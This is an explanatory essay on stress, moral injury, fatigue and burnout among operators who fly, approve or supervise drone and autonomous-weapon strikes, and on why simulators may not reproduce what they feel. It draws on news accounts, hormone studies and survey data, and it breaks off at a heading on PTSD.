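# Stress and Moral Distress in Operators of Lethal Autonomous Weapons, and the Limits of Simulators

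## The people, the weapons and the terms

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. People still launch these weapons, approve targets, watch the attack and in some cases can call it off. "Operator" here means anyone who does any of these things. Taking part in killing can affect operators' bodies, their mental health and their sense of having acted rightly. Armed forces often train operators and test weapons in simulators, where nobody can die. Such a test is good evidence about human oversight (a person's ability to understand, approve, correct or stop what a weapon does) only to the extent that people behave in the simulator as they would in a real attack. They might behave differently because of stress and conscience.

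The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one attack from the pilot's side. Lipa, a Ukrainian drone pilot, and his navigator Bober were flying a small quadcopter, the Bumblebee, towards some warehouses at Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. Another pilot had already tried to hit the site with two ordinary drones, but Russian jammers had stopped both. Bober checked the camera picture against a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa then toggled a switch, and from that point software steered the drone. The radio link dropped during the descent, but the drone kept flying, hit an outside wall and exploded. Footage from another drone left it unclear whether the blast had hurt anyone, but Lipa said, "They will change their location now."

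Lipa and Bober picked the building themselves, so the Bumblebee on that flight was only partly autonomous. A Russian drone that exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 comes closer to the definition. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, its operators sent it towards a particular gas station, and onboard software trained to recognise propane tanks picked the final target. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and killed three civilians. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Neither report quotes anyone who launched such a weapon.

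### Four jobs

In a few minutes, Lipa did work that larger forces divide among people in different rooms or on different continents. The roles of flying and firing, approving, supervising and analysing are worth separating because each gives the operator a different view of the target and a different part in the death.

The most familiar job is flying an armed drone and firing its weapons by remote control. In the crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper, one person flies the drone from a ground station while another aims the camera and the targeting laser. The US Army's Gray Eagle carries missiles for immediate use, according to a study of Army drone operators (Nelson et al., 2022). The typical weapon in Ukraine is a much smaller first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot in video goggles steers into the target. Even in this job, the person who fires may not choose the target. A New York Times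 article in the Las Vegas Sun (2022) follows Kevin Larson, a Reaper pilot who launched at least 188 airstrikes. Someone whom pilots like him called "the customer" chose the targets. This could be a ground commander, the CIA or a Special Operations cell.

Approving means saying yes to a target that software proposes. The clearest examples are targeting programs such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System and the Israeli military's Lavender, which sift intelligence data and present candidate targets to a person who may know the target only as an entry on a screen. FPV drones with automatic terminal guidance fall between approving and plain firing. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes a module, Underdog, that enlarges objects of interest in a window on the pilot's display. If the pilot accepts "pixel lock", the drone flies the last stretch alone, a distance of up to 2,000 metres by the summer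 of 2025. The New York Times reported that the company had delivered more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year. With the Russian Tyuvik, too, an operator determines the target and the drone strikes it without a pilot's signal, according to its developers, whom the Institute for the Study of War cites. For some pilots, the guidance matters more as technical help than as a moral change. A Ukrainian pilot called Mex told Reuters that without it he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025).

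A supervisor watches a weapon that will attack unless someone stops it. An old example is the American Patriot missile-defence system, which has an automatic mode in which it engages incoming missiles while the crew monitors and can intervene, sometimes with seconds to do so. Janusz, a NORDA test pilot, demonstrated the same power over a small drone for The New York Times. He locked an unarmed quadcopter on to a moving car, took his hands off the controller, and took control back when the drone had almost reached the windshield. Lipa could not have done that at Borysivka, because he had lost his link to the drone. Jamming is a main reason for building such weapons, but it also stops a supervisor from intervening. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia flew with about half a dozen others, none of which gave off radio traffic, so the people who launched it probably had no way to call it back.

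Finally, analysts watch the video and tell others what it shows. They do not fire weapons, and The Nation's *The Side of Drone Warfare No One Is Talking About* describes many junior analysts as barely out of high school. How people interpret the video can determine who dies. In August 2021, an American drone crew followed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, around Kabul as he ran errands. The watchers mistook some of what he did, such as loading water containers into his car, for something else. The strike killed ten people (The Intercept, 2021).

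Some evidence suggests that an operator's job affects their later mental state. In *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) review research on drones and mental health and report more guilt and shame among operators who carry out strikes than among those who only watch. They call part of this evidence preliminary. The operators were also not randomly assigned to their jobs, so the job may not account for all of the difference.

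### The people researchers have studied instead

No published health study appears to cover operators of weapons that select their own targets, though armed forces keep some research secret. The review by Xue and colleagues deals with drone crews and with troops under drone attack. Báo Mới's *Vết thương vô hình sau những trận chiến UAV*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a review in *BMJ Military Health* of 14 studies of drone operators from Britain, the United States, Australia, Italy and Israel. The lack of studies isn't surprising if the first autonomous killings date from about 2024.

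Even the evidence on drone crews has large gaps. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*, a British study, reports that robust research is scarce and mostly samples Americans. The war in Ukraine has the most drone pilots but has contributed very little evidence. Valentin Kovalski, a Ukrainian reserve officer cited in Adevărul's *Sindromul „cerului sfâșiat”*, says that no representative study of the mental health of Ukrainian FPV crews exists. The US Congress has ordered the Pentagon to compare drone pilots and imagery analysts with other aircrew, with a deadline of December 2026, according to Military Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). That study should improve the American figures, but its remit, as the article describes it, does not single out people who supervise autonomous weapons.

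Claims about those people therefore rest on substitutes.

| Group | What probably carries over | What may not |
|---|---|---|
| Drone crews | Killing, or watching a death, through a screen; long shifts; waiting | A human chose the target, and the crew often watched that person for a long time |
| Other combatants | Guilt, shame and anger after killing, failing to help, or betrayal by commanders | Danger, noise and smell; life with a deployed unit |
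| Police | A fast decision to shoot, for which one person answers | Close range and a threat to the officer's own life; no software making the choice |
| Laboratory volunteers | Habits of trusting or overruling software; reactions to time pressure | Nobody dies; most have no military training; a session lasts hours, not years |

Drone crews are the nearest match, but the danger they face varies widely. A former British pilot quoted by Báo Mới said the most dangerous part of his day was the drive to work. In *‘In war you can’t start over’*, Ward interviewed Kateryna Avdieieva, a Ukrainian sergeant, for the British broadcaster LBC. She sometimes flew reconnaissance drones from positions only about a kilometre from enemy lines, and the crew that relieved hers at one position ended up in a firefight. If her heart races during a mission, the cause may be her own danger as much as anything on the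 monitor. Reaper crews in Nevada are spared most of that danger, so researchers can study the effects of killing largely apart from it. Their position is also closer to that of someone supervising an autonomous weapon from a distant base.

A Reaper crew may know its target far better than such a supervisor would. Seth Norrholm, a psychiatry researcher at Wayne State University, told Military Times that crews follow some people for weeks, months or even years, and see them eat with their families and play football before the order to kill comes. Duque, in *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field*, summarises a 2023 review by Norrholm and colleagues that attributes much of the strain to this closeness, and to moving from watching to killing to inspecting the damage within minutes. Someone who approves a software-generated list learns little about the targets,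 so we shouldn't assume that all of the drone crews' distress would carry over to that person. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, and distance without intimacy might well be easier to bear.

Police forces tend to treat a shooting as an event that needs attention. Larson's mother was a police officer who ran stress debriefings, and officers in her department who shot someone had to take time off and see a psychologist. But after Larson had flown 650 combat missions, his personnel file listed his combat service as "none", according to the Las Vegas Sun. Some of what looks like an effect of killing may come from how an institution treats people afterwards.

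### Six words for what can go wrong

Acute stress is the body's reaction to a demand that a person judges threatening or important. It involves a fast response through the nerves and a slower one through hormones such as cortisol. It can help performance, and it normally passes. Fatigue is a loss of alertness and capacity after long work or poor sleep, and rest usually relieves it. Burnout is a longer-lasting state of exhaustion, cynicism about the work and reduced effectiveness in it, caused by the job itself.

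Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis that requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by lasting symptoms: intrusive memories, avoidance, more negative mood and beliefs, and heightened alarm. Xue and colleagues write that remote operators often don't meet the exposure requirement because nothing threatened them. That reading seems too strict. Under the American diagnostic manual, repeated exposure to the distressing details of other people's trauma also counts, even through a screen if it is part of the person's work. The manual's text also lists killing the enemy as a risk factor for military personnel. How clinicians interpret the clause on repeated exposure affects how many drone operators count as having PTSD.

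The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984 for the distress of nurses who knew the right thing to do but whose institutions made it nearly impossible. *Moral Injury in Mental Health Nursing* points out that this distress often ends when the constraint does. It need not lead to anything worse, though repeated episodes may make that more likely.

Moral injury is the more lasting condition, and centres on guilt, shame, anger or loss of trust. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay developed the idea from his work with American veterans of Vietnam, in *Achilles in Vietnam* (1994). He held that it required someone with legitimate authority to betray what is right when the stakes were high. In 2009 Brett Litz and colleagues widened the definition to include acts that people commit, fail to prevent or witness. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* describes this as a shift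 in focus from relationships to damage inside the individual. If a weapon kills a family while its supervisor hesitates over the stop button, Litz's definition directs attention to the supervisor's failure to act, while Shay's directs it to the commanders who supplied a weapon that nobody could stop in time.

Researchers call the triggering event a "potentially morally injurious event". In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, 504 people reported a morally challenging situation on deployment, and eight reached the study's cutoff for moral injury. A different questionnaire or cutoff would give a different number, but most people who experience such an event do not develop moral injury. *Exploring the association between moral injury and posttraumatic stress symptoms*, a study of Canadian public safety personnel, notes that moral injury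 is not a diagnosis. A clinic's count of disorders can therefore miss it.

Dmytro Havinskyi's case shows how these conditions can occur separately. He flew small drones for Ukraine until 2023, and near Bakhmut he was ordered to kill a badly wounded Russian who was crawling for cover. He dropped a second grenade. "Finishing off the wounded, that's not right," he told The Kyiv Independent in *'You try not to look at the face'*. He added that the man would have bled to death anyway, then said that perhaps he was only justifying it to himself. Acting under orders against one's own judgement is moral distress almost by definition. Nothing in his account suggests burnout, and he says he was generally fine the day after a kill, which does not sound like PTSD, though an interview is not enough for a diagnosis. It is harder to tell whether he has a moral injury, because he also feels that something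 is "still lingering" in him. Serhii, another pilot in the same article, worked twelve-hour days and says that killing Russian soldiers never troubled him, so he could have been exhausted without any moral distress.

### Simulators, fidelity and stakes

A simulator is an artificial version of a task, used for training or testing. Its fidelity is how closely it matches the real task, whether physically (the equipment and events) or psychologically (what the person feels and thinks). Its stakes are what depends on the outcome, and for whom. People often confuse fidelity with stakes and assume that a realistic enough simulator must feel like war.

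The difference between a simulator and the real job is unusually easy to see for drone operators, because they already work on a screen. A simulator can copy the monitor, the controls and even recorded footage almost exactly. Avdieieva, who plays video games, told Ward that she partly understood the comparison with her work, but her objection was unrelated to picture quality: "In a game you can save and start over. In war you can't."

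Stakes can also be high when physical fidelity is low. A trainee's career may depend on an exam in a crude desktop simulator, even though no target is at risk. Janusz's test flights used a real drone and a real car with a driver inside. The drone carried no explosive and no one intended to hit anyone, but a slow reaction could have sent it through the windshield. A volunteer who wrongly believed that an attack on the screen was real might feel much of what an operator feels, even though no life depended on the result. Most training and testing takes place in low-stakes simulators, where participants know that no one can be harmed and that little depends on how they do.

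## How the body responds during a strike

In *The Distance Paradox*, Peter Lee, who researches the ethics of war at the University of Portsmouth, describes a real strike by a British Reaper. He was sitting with the crew in the control station when a controller radioed them clearance to fire. After a countdown from three, the pilot squeezed the trigger. In the silence that followed, Lee noticed that he had stopped breathing, and he could tell through his headset that everyone else had too.

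### From appraisal to recovery

An acute stress response begins with appraisal, the brain's assessment of what an event means for something the person cares about. The same ten seconds of video has a very different meaning depending on whether it is a training clip, a recording of someone else's strike or a live feed from a drone that the viewer controls. Appraisal can start long before a launch. A crew that has followed a man for hours may react when an order to kill him starts to look likely, and again if a child walks into view.

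When the brain registers that something important is at stake, the sympathetic nervous system responds within seconds by speeding up the heart, tightening many blood vessels and activating the sweat glands. At the same time, the vagus nerve, which slows the heart at rest, becomes less active, and this alone can quicken the pulse within a beat or two. The adrenal glands release adrenaline into the blood, which keeps the reaction going for minutes.

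A slower chain of hormones starts in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. The hypothalamus releases corticotropin-releasing hormone, which causes the pituitary gland to release adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH) into the blood. ACTH causes the outer layer of the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Cortisol raises blood sugar, limits inflammation and helps adrenaline act on the heart and blood vessels. It also acts on the brain and pituitary to slow its own production.

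*Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses* (Dickerson and Kemeny, 2004), a meta-analysis of 208 laboratory studies with 6,153 healthy adults, provides the best figures for the timing of this chain. Cortisol peaked 21 to 40 minutes after a stressful task began. ACTH, which 39 of the studies also measured, peaked earlier, at about 11 to 20 minutes.

If stress begins when the crew launches a Hellfire missile at 14:00, the operator's heart may already be racing at impact, usually well under a minute later. Cortisol would not peak until some time between 14:21 and 14:40, when the crew may be examining the damage. Any raised cortisol in the pilot's blood at launch must therefore come from something earlier, such as the hunt for the target or an argument over whether to shoot. Researchers studying how stress affects the decision to fire need to account for these earlier events.

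Heart rate usually settles within minutes of the end of a brief demand, but cortisol takes longer. In Dickerson and Kemeny's data, it returned to its starting level, on average, by 41 to 60 minutes after the task ended. The most potent tasks still had a measurable effect at that point, mainly because they had raised cortisol to a higher peak. Unlike a laboratory task, a strike often has no clear end. If the crew has to keep the camera on a wounded man, the demand continues after the explosion.

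### What the measurements show

Researchers can track these changes with skin sensors and saliva samples. Each measure captures a different part of the response but also changes for reasons unrelated to killing.

| Measure | What it mainly reflects | Time course | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | The combined effect of the sympathetic and vagus nerves | Changes within seconds and usually settles within minutes | Movement, posture, speech, heat, caffeine, mental effort |
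| Heart rate variability | Depends on the statistic; RMSSD mostly reflects the vagus nerve | Researchers usually record for several minutes | Breathing, movement, age, fitness, mental effort, missed beats |
| Skin conductance | Sweat gland activity, which sympathetic nerves control | Rises about one to three seconds after an event | Room temperature, movement, deep breaths, speech, surprise |
| Salivary cortisol | The unbound, active cortisol in the blood | Peaks 21 to 40 minutes after the stress begins | Time of day, waking time, poor sleep, food, caffeine, nicotine, exercise |

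RMSSD, short for "root mean square of successive differences", is a common way to express heart rate variability. It measures how much the time between heartbeats changes from one beat to the next. For N intervals, written RR₁ to RRₙ, the formula is:

RMSSD = √[ Σ(RRᵢ₊₁ − RRᵢ)² / (N − 1) ]

If four successive intervals are 800, 780, 810 and 790 milliseconds (ms), the differences between neighbours are −20, +30 and −20 ms. Their squares, 400, 900 and 400, add up to 1,700. Dividing by three gives about 567, and the square root is about 24 ms.

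The average interval in that example is 795 ms, or roughly 75 beats a minute. Intervals of 790, 800, 795 and 795 ms have the same average, but their RMSSD is only about 6.5 ms. So two operators with the same heart rate can differ in variability, and low variability often goes with stress or concentration. Four intervals are far too few for a reliable measurement, and small recording errors can greatly change the result. If the sensor in the first example missed the beat between the second and third intervals, it would record 800, 1,590 and 790 ms, and the RMSSD would jump from 24 to about 795 ms.

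Breathing also makes RMSSD harder to interpret. The heart normally speeds up a little as a person inhales and slows as they exhale, which accounts for much of the variation that RMSSD measures. When Lee and the Reaper crew held their breath, that source of variation would have stopped for a few seconds. A drop in RMSSD at that moment could come from the held breath as well as from whatever made them hold it.

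Mental effort is harder to separate from stress because a strike involves both. A pilot who is keeping the aircraft in position, listening to the radio and reading a screen may have a fast pulse even if the target is an empty truck. To isolate the effect of killing, researchers would have to compare a strike with an equally demanding part of the same crew's shift in which nobody fired. A resting measurement from earlier in the day would not be enough. They would also have to record any coffee the crew drank while waiting.

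Time of day can hide a cortisol response almost entirely. Cortisol climbs steeply around waking and then declines until late evening. Dickerson and Kemeny express each change as an effect size, the rise in cortisol divided by the normal spread between people before the task. The average effect was 0.46 in afternoon studies but only 0.14 in morning studies, when the natural decline offsets some of any rise from stress. Cortisol is even harder to interpret in drone crews on rotating night shifts, because their body clocks may not match local time.

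In 1952 researchers studied combat stress in Korea and reported changes in soldiers' blood cells, including low white cell counts. United States Army Forces, Far East, replied in its *Comments on Technical Memorandum* that low counts at certain examinations did not prove that the count was always low, since it normally varies over the day.

### What raises cortisol

Dickerson and Kemeny's analysis suggests that an experience can be very unpleasant without raising cortisol. On average, laboratory stress raised cortisol by 0.31 of a standard deviation, but the effect depended heavily on whether other people could judge the participant's performance and whether the participant lacked control. Participants lacked control when no amount of effort could bring success or prevent a bad outcome.

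| Type of task | Example | Average effect on cortisol |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Watching a film | −0.07 |
| Active, without judgement or loss of control | Solvable puzzles with no time limit | −0.08 |
| Active and uncontrollable | Arithmetic against an impossible deadline | 0.32 |
| Active and judged | A speech to an audience | 0.35 |
| Active, uncontrollable and judged | A speech and rushed arithmetic before an audience | 0.92 |

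The first two averages did not differ reliably from zero. The last is nearly three times as large as the effect of either feature alone.

Members of a Reaper crew can be judged by others during a strike. The pilot, sensor operator and intelligence coordinator hear one another's mistakes, as does the controller on the radio, and video of the attack can go to people who were not in the room. In the laboratory studies, a live audience had more effect than a camera. But a crew member's audience may be friends who share the responsibility, rather than a panel of strangers grading a speech. Dickerson and Kemeny excluded experimental conditions in which participants had such support, so their figures could overstate the effect on a close crew.

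Loss of control varies much more from one strike to another. In an interview for *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies* (Brookman-Byrne, 2020), Lee says that British Reaper crews can refuse a shot, and can abort an attack while the missile is in the air if a civilian enters the blast zone. An ordinary strike on a clearly identified target might therefore feel quite controllable, unless a civilian appears too late for the crew to abort. Someone supervising an autonomous weapon loses control in the same sense when the radio link fails, as it did for Lipa during the attack at Borysivka.

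Some of the worst moments don't fit any of the laboratory categories well. Ross, a British intelligence coordinator whom Lee interviewed, saw an explosion kill a US Marine he was watching through a drone's camera. Ross asked himself what he had missed and what he could have done to stop it. The experiments would class him as a passive viewer, and passive tasks had no reliable effect on cortisol. But nobody in those experiments was responsible for protecting the people in the film, so the −0.07 for passive tasks is weak evidence that watching a real death has no physical effect.

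Cortisol is also limited as a measure of how people feel. In 69 of the studies, participants rated their mood before and after the task. The tasks upset them considerably, with an average effect of 1.04, but the more distressing tasks did not produce larger cortisol responses. Being judged and losing control raised cortisol without making the tasks more distressing. An operator who approves a target alone and unobserved, with plenty of time, might therefore show almost no change in cortisol and still feel terrible about it.

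Later evidence supports part of this account. Miller (2009), commenting on a newer meta-analysis, accepted that cortisol rose in response to stressors that seemed likely to cause a sense of threat, worry about others' judgement, or rumination (repeatedly dwelling on an event). Beyond that, he saw little evidence that particular thoughts and emotions produced distinct bodily responses. Rumination might be the most relevant of the three for drone crews, who often have to look closely at what they have just done.

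All the tasks in Dickerson and Kemeny's analysis lasted an hour or less, and none had any purpose outside the laboratory. The results are a reasonable guide to which features of a strike deserve attention, but we can't use them to estimate how large the body's response would be when a person's life depends on the task.

### Hormones in Korea and Vietnam

Measurements from real wars fill some of that gap, although the people measured faced death themselves. During the Korean War, researchers collected soldiers' urine over 24-hour periods near the front and measured 17-hydroxycorticosteroids, which reflect how much cortisol the body has produced. According to Friedl, Nindl and Potter (2026), in *Stress-associated testosterone suppression*, levels rose under the threat of artillery and did not steadily decline among men who stayed at the front, whose hormone systems kept responding instead of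 wearing out.

In Vietnam, the psychiatrist Peter Bourne studied helicopter ambulance crews and a team of American Special Forces soldiers. For Friedl and colleagues, the main lesson is that the men's stress response depended on how they appraised their situation. Hormone levels varied with the mission, the man's role and how much control he thought he had, and did not rise in proportion to the objective danger. This makes it more plausible that someone in no danger, such as a drone pilot in Nevada, could react strongly.

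The Special Forces study is the more useful of the two for thinking about command. Bourne's *Observations on Group Behavior in a Special Forces A Team* describes two officers and ten enlisted men in a camp about six miles from the Cambodian border. Bourne and a technician lived with them from May to July 1966, when the start of the monsoon had made a large attack more likely. They kept a daily log and collected 24-hour urine samples from every man. The large attack never came, but several members of the team died during those months, including successive commanders.

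Each day, tension in the camp grew through the late afternoon, peaked between sunset and midnight, and had mostly gone by morning. The men disliked waiting behind barbed wire and competed for places on patrols, even though most deaths occurred on patrol. Several told Bourne that they wished the enemy would attack and get it over with.

Friedl and colleagues say that people in decision-making roles often had steadier hormone levels than subordinates, whose jobs involved watchfulness and little control. But the original hormone paper, which Bourne published in 1968 with Robert Rose and John Mason, is better known for reporting the opposite, that levels rose among those in command and fell among most of the men when an attack seemed closest. These accounts can't both describe the same result, so the study is not reliable evidence that giving orders protects a person from stress.

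Either pattern could be readily explained. The captain had more information and more freedom to act, which should have made his situation feel more controllable. But he was also usually young and less experienced than some of his sergeants, and the team pressed him to prove himself on dangerous missions, which is a severe form of judgement by an audience. Being in charge can thus reduce one cause of a cortisol response, lack of control, while strengthening another, judgement by others. The group included only two officers, so their personalities could explain any difference as easily as their rank.

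The method is also less useful for studying strikes because a full day's urine combines the tense hours after sunset with the calm of the morning. It can show that one day was harder than another, but not what happened in a given minute. A short burst of cortisol after an explosion could go unnoticed in the daily total.

More recent studies take blood samples during or around the event. The scoping review *An Examination of Subjective and Objective Measures of Stress in Tactical Populations* included twelve studies that measured hormones in blood, seven of which found significant rises in cortisol during operational tasks. Experience can weaken this response. In Norwegian parachute training, which Friedl and colleagues also describe, the first jumps raised cortisol, but levels returned to normal as trainees repeated the jump successfully. A Reaper pilot's response might also weaken over many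 strikes, but it might not, because parachutists learn that they will probably be safe, whereas a strike that goes as planned still kills someone.

### What Reaper crews feel

A British Reaper crew member who had killed people both from conventional aircraft and by remote control told Lee, "The body's reactions are the same – it surprised me." The crew member described a dry mouth, hair standing up on the back of the neck, tense muscles and a sick feeling in the stomach. A dry mouth and raised hair are typical effects of sympathetic activity. The crew member connected the feelings with knowing what was about to happen, which fits a response that starts when a person appraises the situation, before the missile leaves the aircraft.

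Fast jet pilots feel the force of acceleration and could be hurt in a crash or by enemy fire, while Reaper crews face none of this. If the reaction felt the same in both aircraft, knowing that they are about to kill could cause a good part of it. Lee's other interviews suggest that the feelings can return without a strike. A sensor operator who had helped to destroy a checkpoint said that talking about it still turned their stomach.

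Watching a strike, without firing the weapon, seems to be enough to cause a physical response. Lee told Brookman-Byrne that he had a "visceral, gut-wrenching" response to the first two strikes he watched, which killed seven people in total. When the dust cleared and he saw the bodies, he smelled burnt flesh and surgical chemicals that nobody else in the control station could smell. He later recognised the odour from a military hospital in Cyprus, where he had worked as a chaplain in 2003. His past shaped much of his reaction, and another visitor might have felt much less.

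Lee gathered these memories of sensations through interviews and observation, without attaching heart monitors to the crews or testing their saliva. People are often poor judges of their own pulse, and someone who remembers the two kinds of strike as equally upsetting may have had quite different hormone levels in each. The crew member's comparison is good evidence that killing from a Reaper felt to one experienced person like killing from a cockpit, but weaker evidence that the bodily responses were equally strong.

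Drone crews would be unusually good subjects for a direct test of how the body responds to a strike. *Portable Biosensors for Psychophysiological Stress Monitoring of a Helicopter Crew* describes most earlier stress research on military aircrew as work on special groups such as paratroopers, whose hearts must also cope with the physical strain of a jump. A Reaper crew works seated in a ground station, where sensors could stay in place for a whole shift and the mission recording would give the exact time of each launch. Saliva samples taken about every ten minutes, on days with and without a strike, could separate the effect of firing from the effects of workload and time of day.

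## Fatigue, burnout and PTSD in drone crews

A cortisol response usually ends about an hour after the event that caused it, but the crew's shift continues, and they work again the next night. Over months, these hours can exhaust a crew even if it never fires a missile. In surveys of drone crews, exhaustion is much more common than PTSD, and crews often blame their schedules for it.

### Nights, long watches and too few people

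The Royal Air Force's drone squadrons work 24 hours a day, every day of the year, according to the Independent Medical Expert Group's *The Hazards, Risks and Adverse Health Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2020), an official British review. The US Air Force flew five continuous drone patrols in 2004 and 65 in 2014, and it struggled to find enough people to fly them. When demand surged in its special operations units, Reaper crews had more work than they could cover, so commanders waived crew rest rules.

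A small staff shortage adds many hours to each person's week. Xue and colleagues give 12 hours as a typical shift, so staffing one seat in a control station around the clock takes 14 shifts a week. Four people can cover those shifts by working 42 hours each. If one leaves, the other three have to work 56 hours each, plus any hours needed to cover leave, training or illness.

Night work adds a problem that shorter hours wouldn't fully solve. How sleepy a person feels depends on sleep pressure and the body clock. Sleep pressure is the need for sleep, which builds up while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. The body clock is a rhythm of about 24 hours that promotes alertness during the day and sleep at night. For someone who keeps normal hours, the clock's alerting signal rises through the afternoon and evening and offsets the growing sleep pressure, so most people can still concentrate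 at 8 p.m. On a night shift, the alerting signal fades just as sleep pressure is getting high, and alertness is usually lowest between about 3 and 6 a.m.

Military researchers use models of these processes to predict fatigue. For example, *Identifying Military Rotary-Wing Pilots at Increased Risk of Fatigue Using Biomathematical Modeling*, a study of British helicopter pilots, combined data from wearable motion sensors with a model called SAFTE. The model treats sleep as a store that drains during waking hours. In simplified form:

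predicted effectiveness (%) = 100 × (R / C) + B + I

R is the amount left in the store and C is its full capacity, normally 2,880 units. B is the effect of the body clock, and I is a temporary penalty for grogginess after waking. Each waking minute uses half a unit. Suppose a sensor operator wakes at 8 a.m. with a full store and stays awake through her first night shift. By 4 p.m. she has used 240 units, and the first term is about 92%. By 4 a.m. she has used 600 units, and it is about 79%. The body clock widens this gap, because B is positive in the late afternoon and negative before dawn. These are predictions for an average person, and some people cope with night work much better than others.

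After a night shift, a drone operator will probably sleep too little. She may fall asleep easily at 9 a.m. because her sleep pressure is high, but her body clock is promoting wakefulness and may wake her after four or five hours. She then starts the second night only partly rested. Her clock can adjust to night work, but it often shifts by only about an hour a day, and daylight on the drive home or a weekend with her family can reverse the adjustment. On a rotating schedule, she may change shifts before she has adjusted to the last one.

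The work itself is also tiring. Crews may watch a road or a house for hours while listening to several people on the radio. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) summarises a study of more than 800 drone operators in which the need to watch and listen closely for long periods contributed heavily to fatigue and burnout. This probably applies to people who supervise autonomous weapons too, because watching a quiet screen at night is hard whether a person or a machine chose the target.

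### Going home every day

A Reaper pilot in Nevada may finish a shift, drive home and take a child to school, while a deployed soldier lives among people doing the same job. Psychiatry researcher Seth Norrholm told Military Times that the services had made changes to separate combat from home life more clearly, to prevent what some people call "psychological whiplash". The long-term effects of this whiplash are not yet well understood, according to his 2023 review.

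Commuting takes time that operators could spend asleep, and a family that is awake during the day gives them a reason to get up early after a night shift. In US Air Force surveys, drone operators attributed their burnout to shift work, changes of shift, long hours, and fighting a war while also handling responsibilities at home. When the Air Force began a programme to improve morale among drone crews in 2015, the crews' main concern was too little time away from work. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* found similar stressors among British crews, who most often mentioned the timing of the work and their shift patterns.

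Air Force medical records from October 2003 to June 2019 also suggest that drone crews sleep badly. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and number of deployments, drone pilots had a 32% higher rate of new sleep disorder diagnoses than people in other Air Force jobs. The rate was 10% higher for the other drone crew members, who were sensor operators and intelligence coordinators. But it was also 20% higher for pilots of conventional aircraft, so remote warfare can't be the whole explanation.

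Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational health, risk factors, and protection among unmanned aerial vehicle operator*, surveyed 62 Chinese military drone operators at high altitude. About 40% reported insomnia, 34% fatigue and 32% anxiety, mostly mild. The researchers scored each hazard by how strongly it was associated with symptoms, how many parts of the body it seemed to affect and how many people faced it. Poor work schedules scored highest, at 0.725, barely ahead of lack of oxygen at 0.717. Thin air disturbs sleep on its own, and the survey included no operators at low altitude, so the symptom rates are not a good guide to drone work elsewhere. The ranking is more useful, although people who feel ill may be more likely to call their schedule unreasonable.

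### Burnout

This kind of fatigue can turn into burnout if the schedule never allows a full recovery. The US Air Force has measured burnout with a standard questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory. A high score is not a medical diagnosis, and the burnout rate in any survey depends partly on the cutoff the researchers chose.

Gal and colleagues cite a survey of 296 Predator and Reaper operators based in the United States, in which between 14% and 26% had high levels of exhaustion and burnout. They also cite an American survey of 900 operators who supported the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, in which 46% reported high stress and 29% reported mental exhaustion and burnout. In other Air Force results, about 20% of operators had emotional exhaustion and 11% to 14% had high cynicism. Both rates were lower among airmen in non-combat jobs.

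The comparison with non-combat airmen makes it less likely that the figures just reflect military life in general. It doesn't show that killing causes burnout, because they may also have worked fewer nights. A better comparison would be with people who work the same rotating shifts at a screen but never see a strike, such as air traffic controllers. If the controllers were just as exhausted, the schedule would be the likely cause.

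*Pandemic concerns, occupational stressors, burnout, and psychological distress among U.S. Air Force* (2025) tested a longer chain of causes among American drone personnel during the Covid-19 pandemic. In its model, worries about the pandemic add to problems at work, these lead to burnout, and burnout leads to psychological distress, a broad term for anxiety, low mood and difficulty coping. This order is plausible, but distress could also lead to burnout, since someone already in distress may find the same workload harder to bear.

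Burnout matters for human oversight because a tired or cynical operator may be slower to question an attack. Burnout is also hard to reproduce in a test that lasts only a few hours.

### The 2026 review

According to Báo Mới, which relied on a report in The Telegraph, a review of 14 studies in *BMJ Military Health* found that between 25% and 37% of drone operators had severe emotional exhaustion and between 13% and 16% had psychological distress. In the two studies that covered suicidal thoughts, 4.4% and 8% of operators reported having them. The reviewers named long hours, a shortage of experienced staff, unpredictable shifts and broken sleep as the main reasons for poor mental health.

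Some of these figures don't match other published results. The exhaustion range leaves out the lower American rates, including the 20% figure and most of the 14% to 26% range. The distress range starts above the 10.7% that a US Air Force survey found. The reviewers may have chosen only studies that used a particular questionnaire or cutoff, or the news reports may have simplified their results. The ranges are better treated as rough figures than as the limits of what researchers have found.

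The British figures are easier to check. Báo Mới reports that 70% of British operators in a 2019 study had symptoms that significantly impaired their work. It attributes three more results to "another" study: 30% had symptoms related to PTSD, 20% had moderate depressive symptoms and 10% had moderate or severe anxiety. All four figures are correct, but they come from one survey, *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*, rather than two.

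The suicide figures, 4.4% and 8%, come from only two studies, and such figures depend on what was asked. A question about the past two weeks will produce a lower rate than one about a person's whole life, and thoughts of suicide are much more common than attempts. The figures are enough to justify regular screening of crews, but not to show that drone work makes suicidal thoughts more likely than other military jobs do.

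### How common is PTSD?

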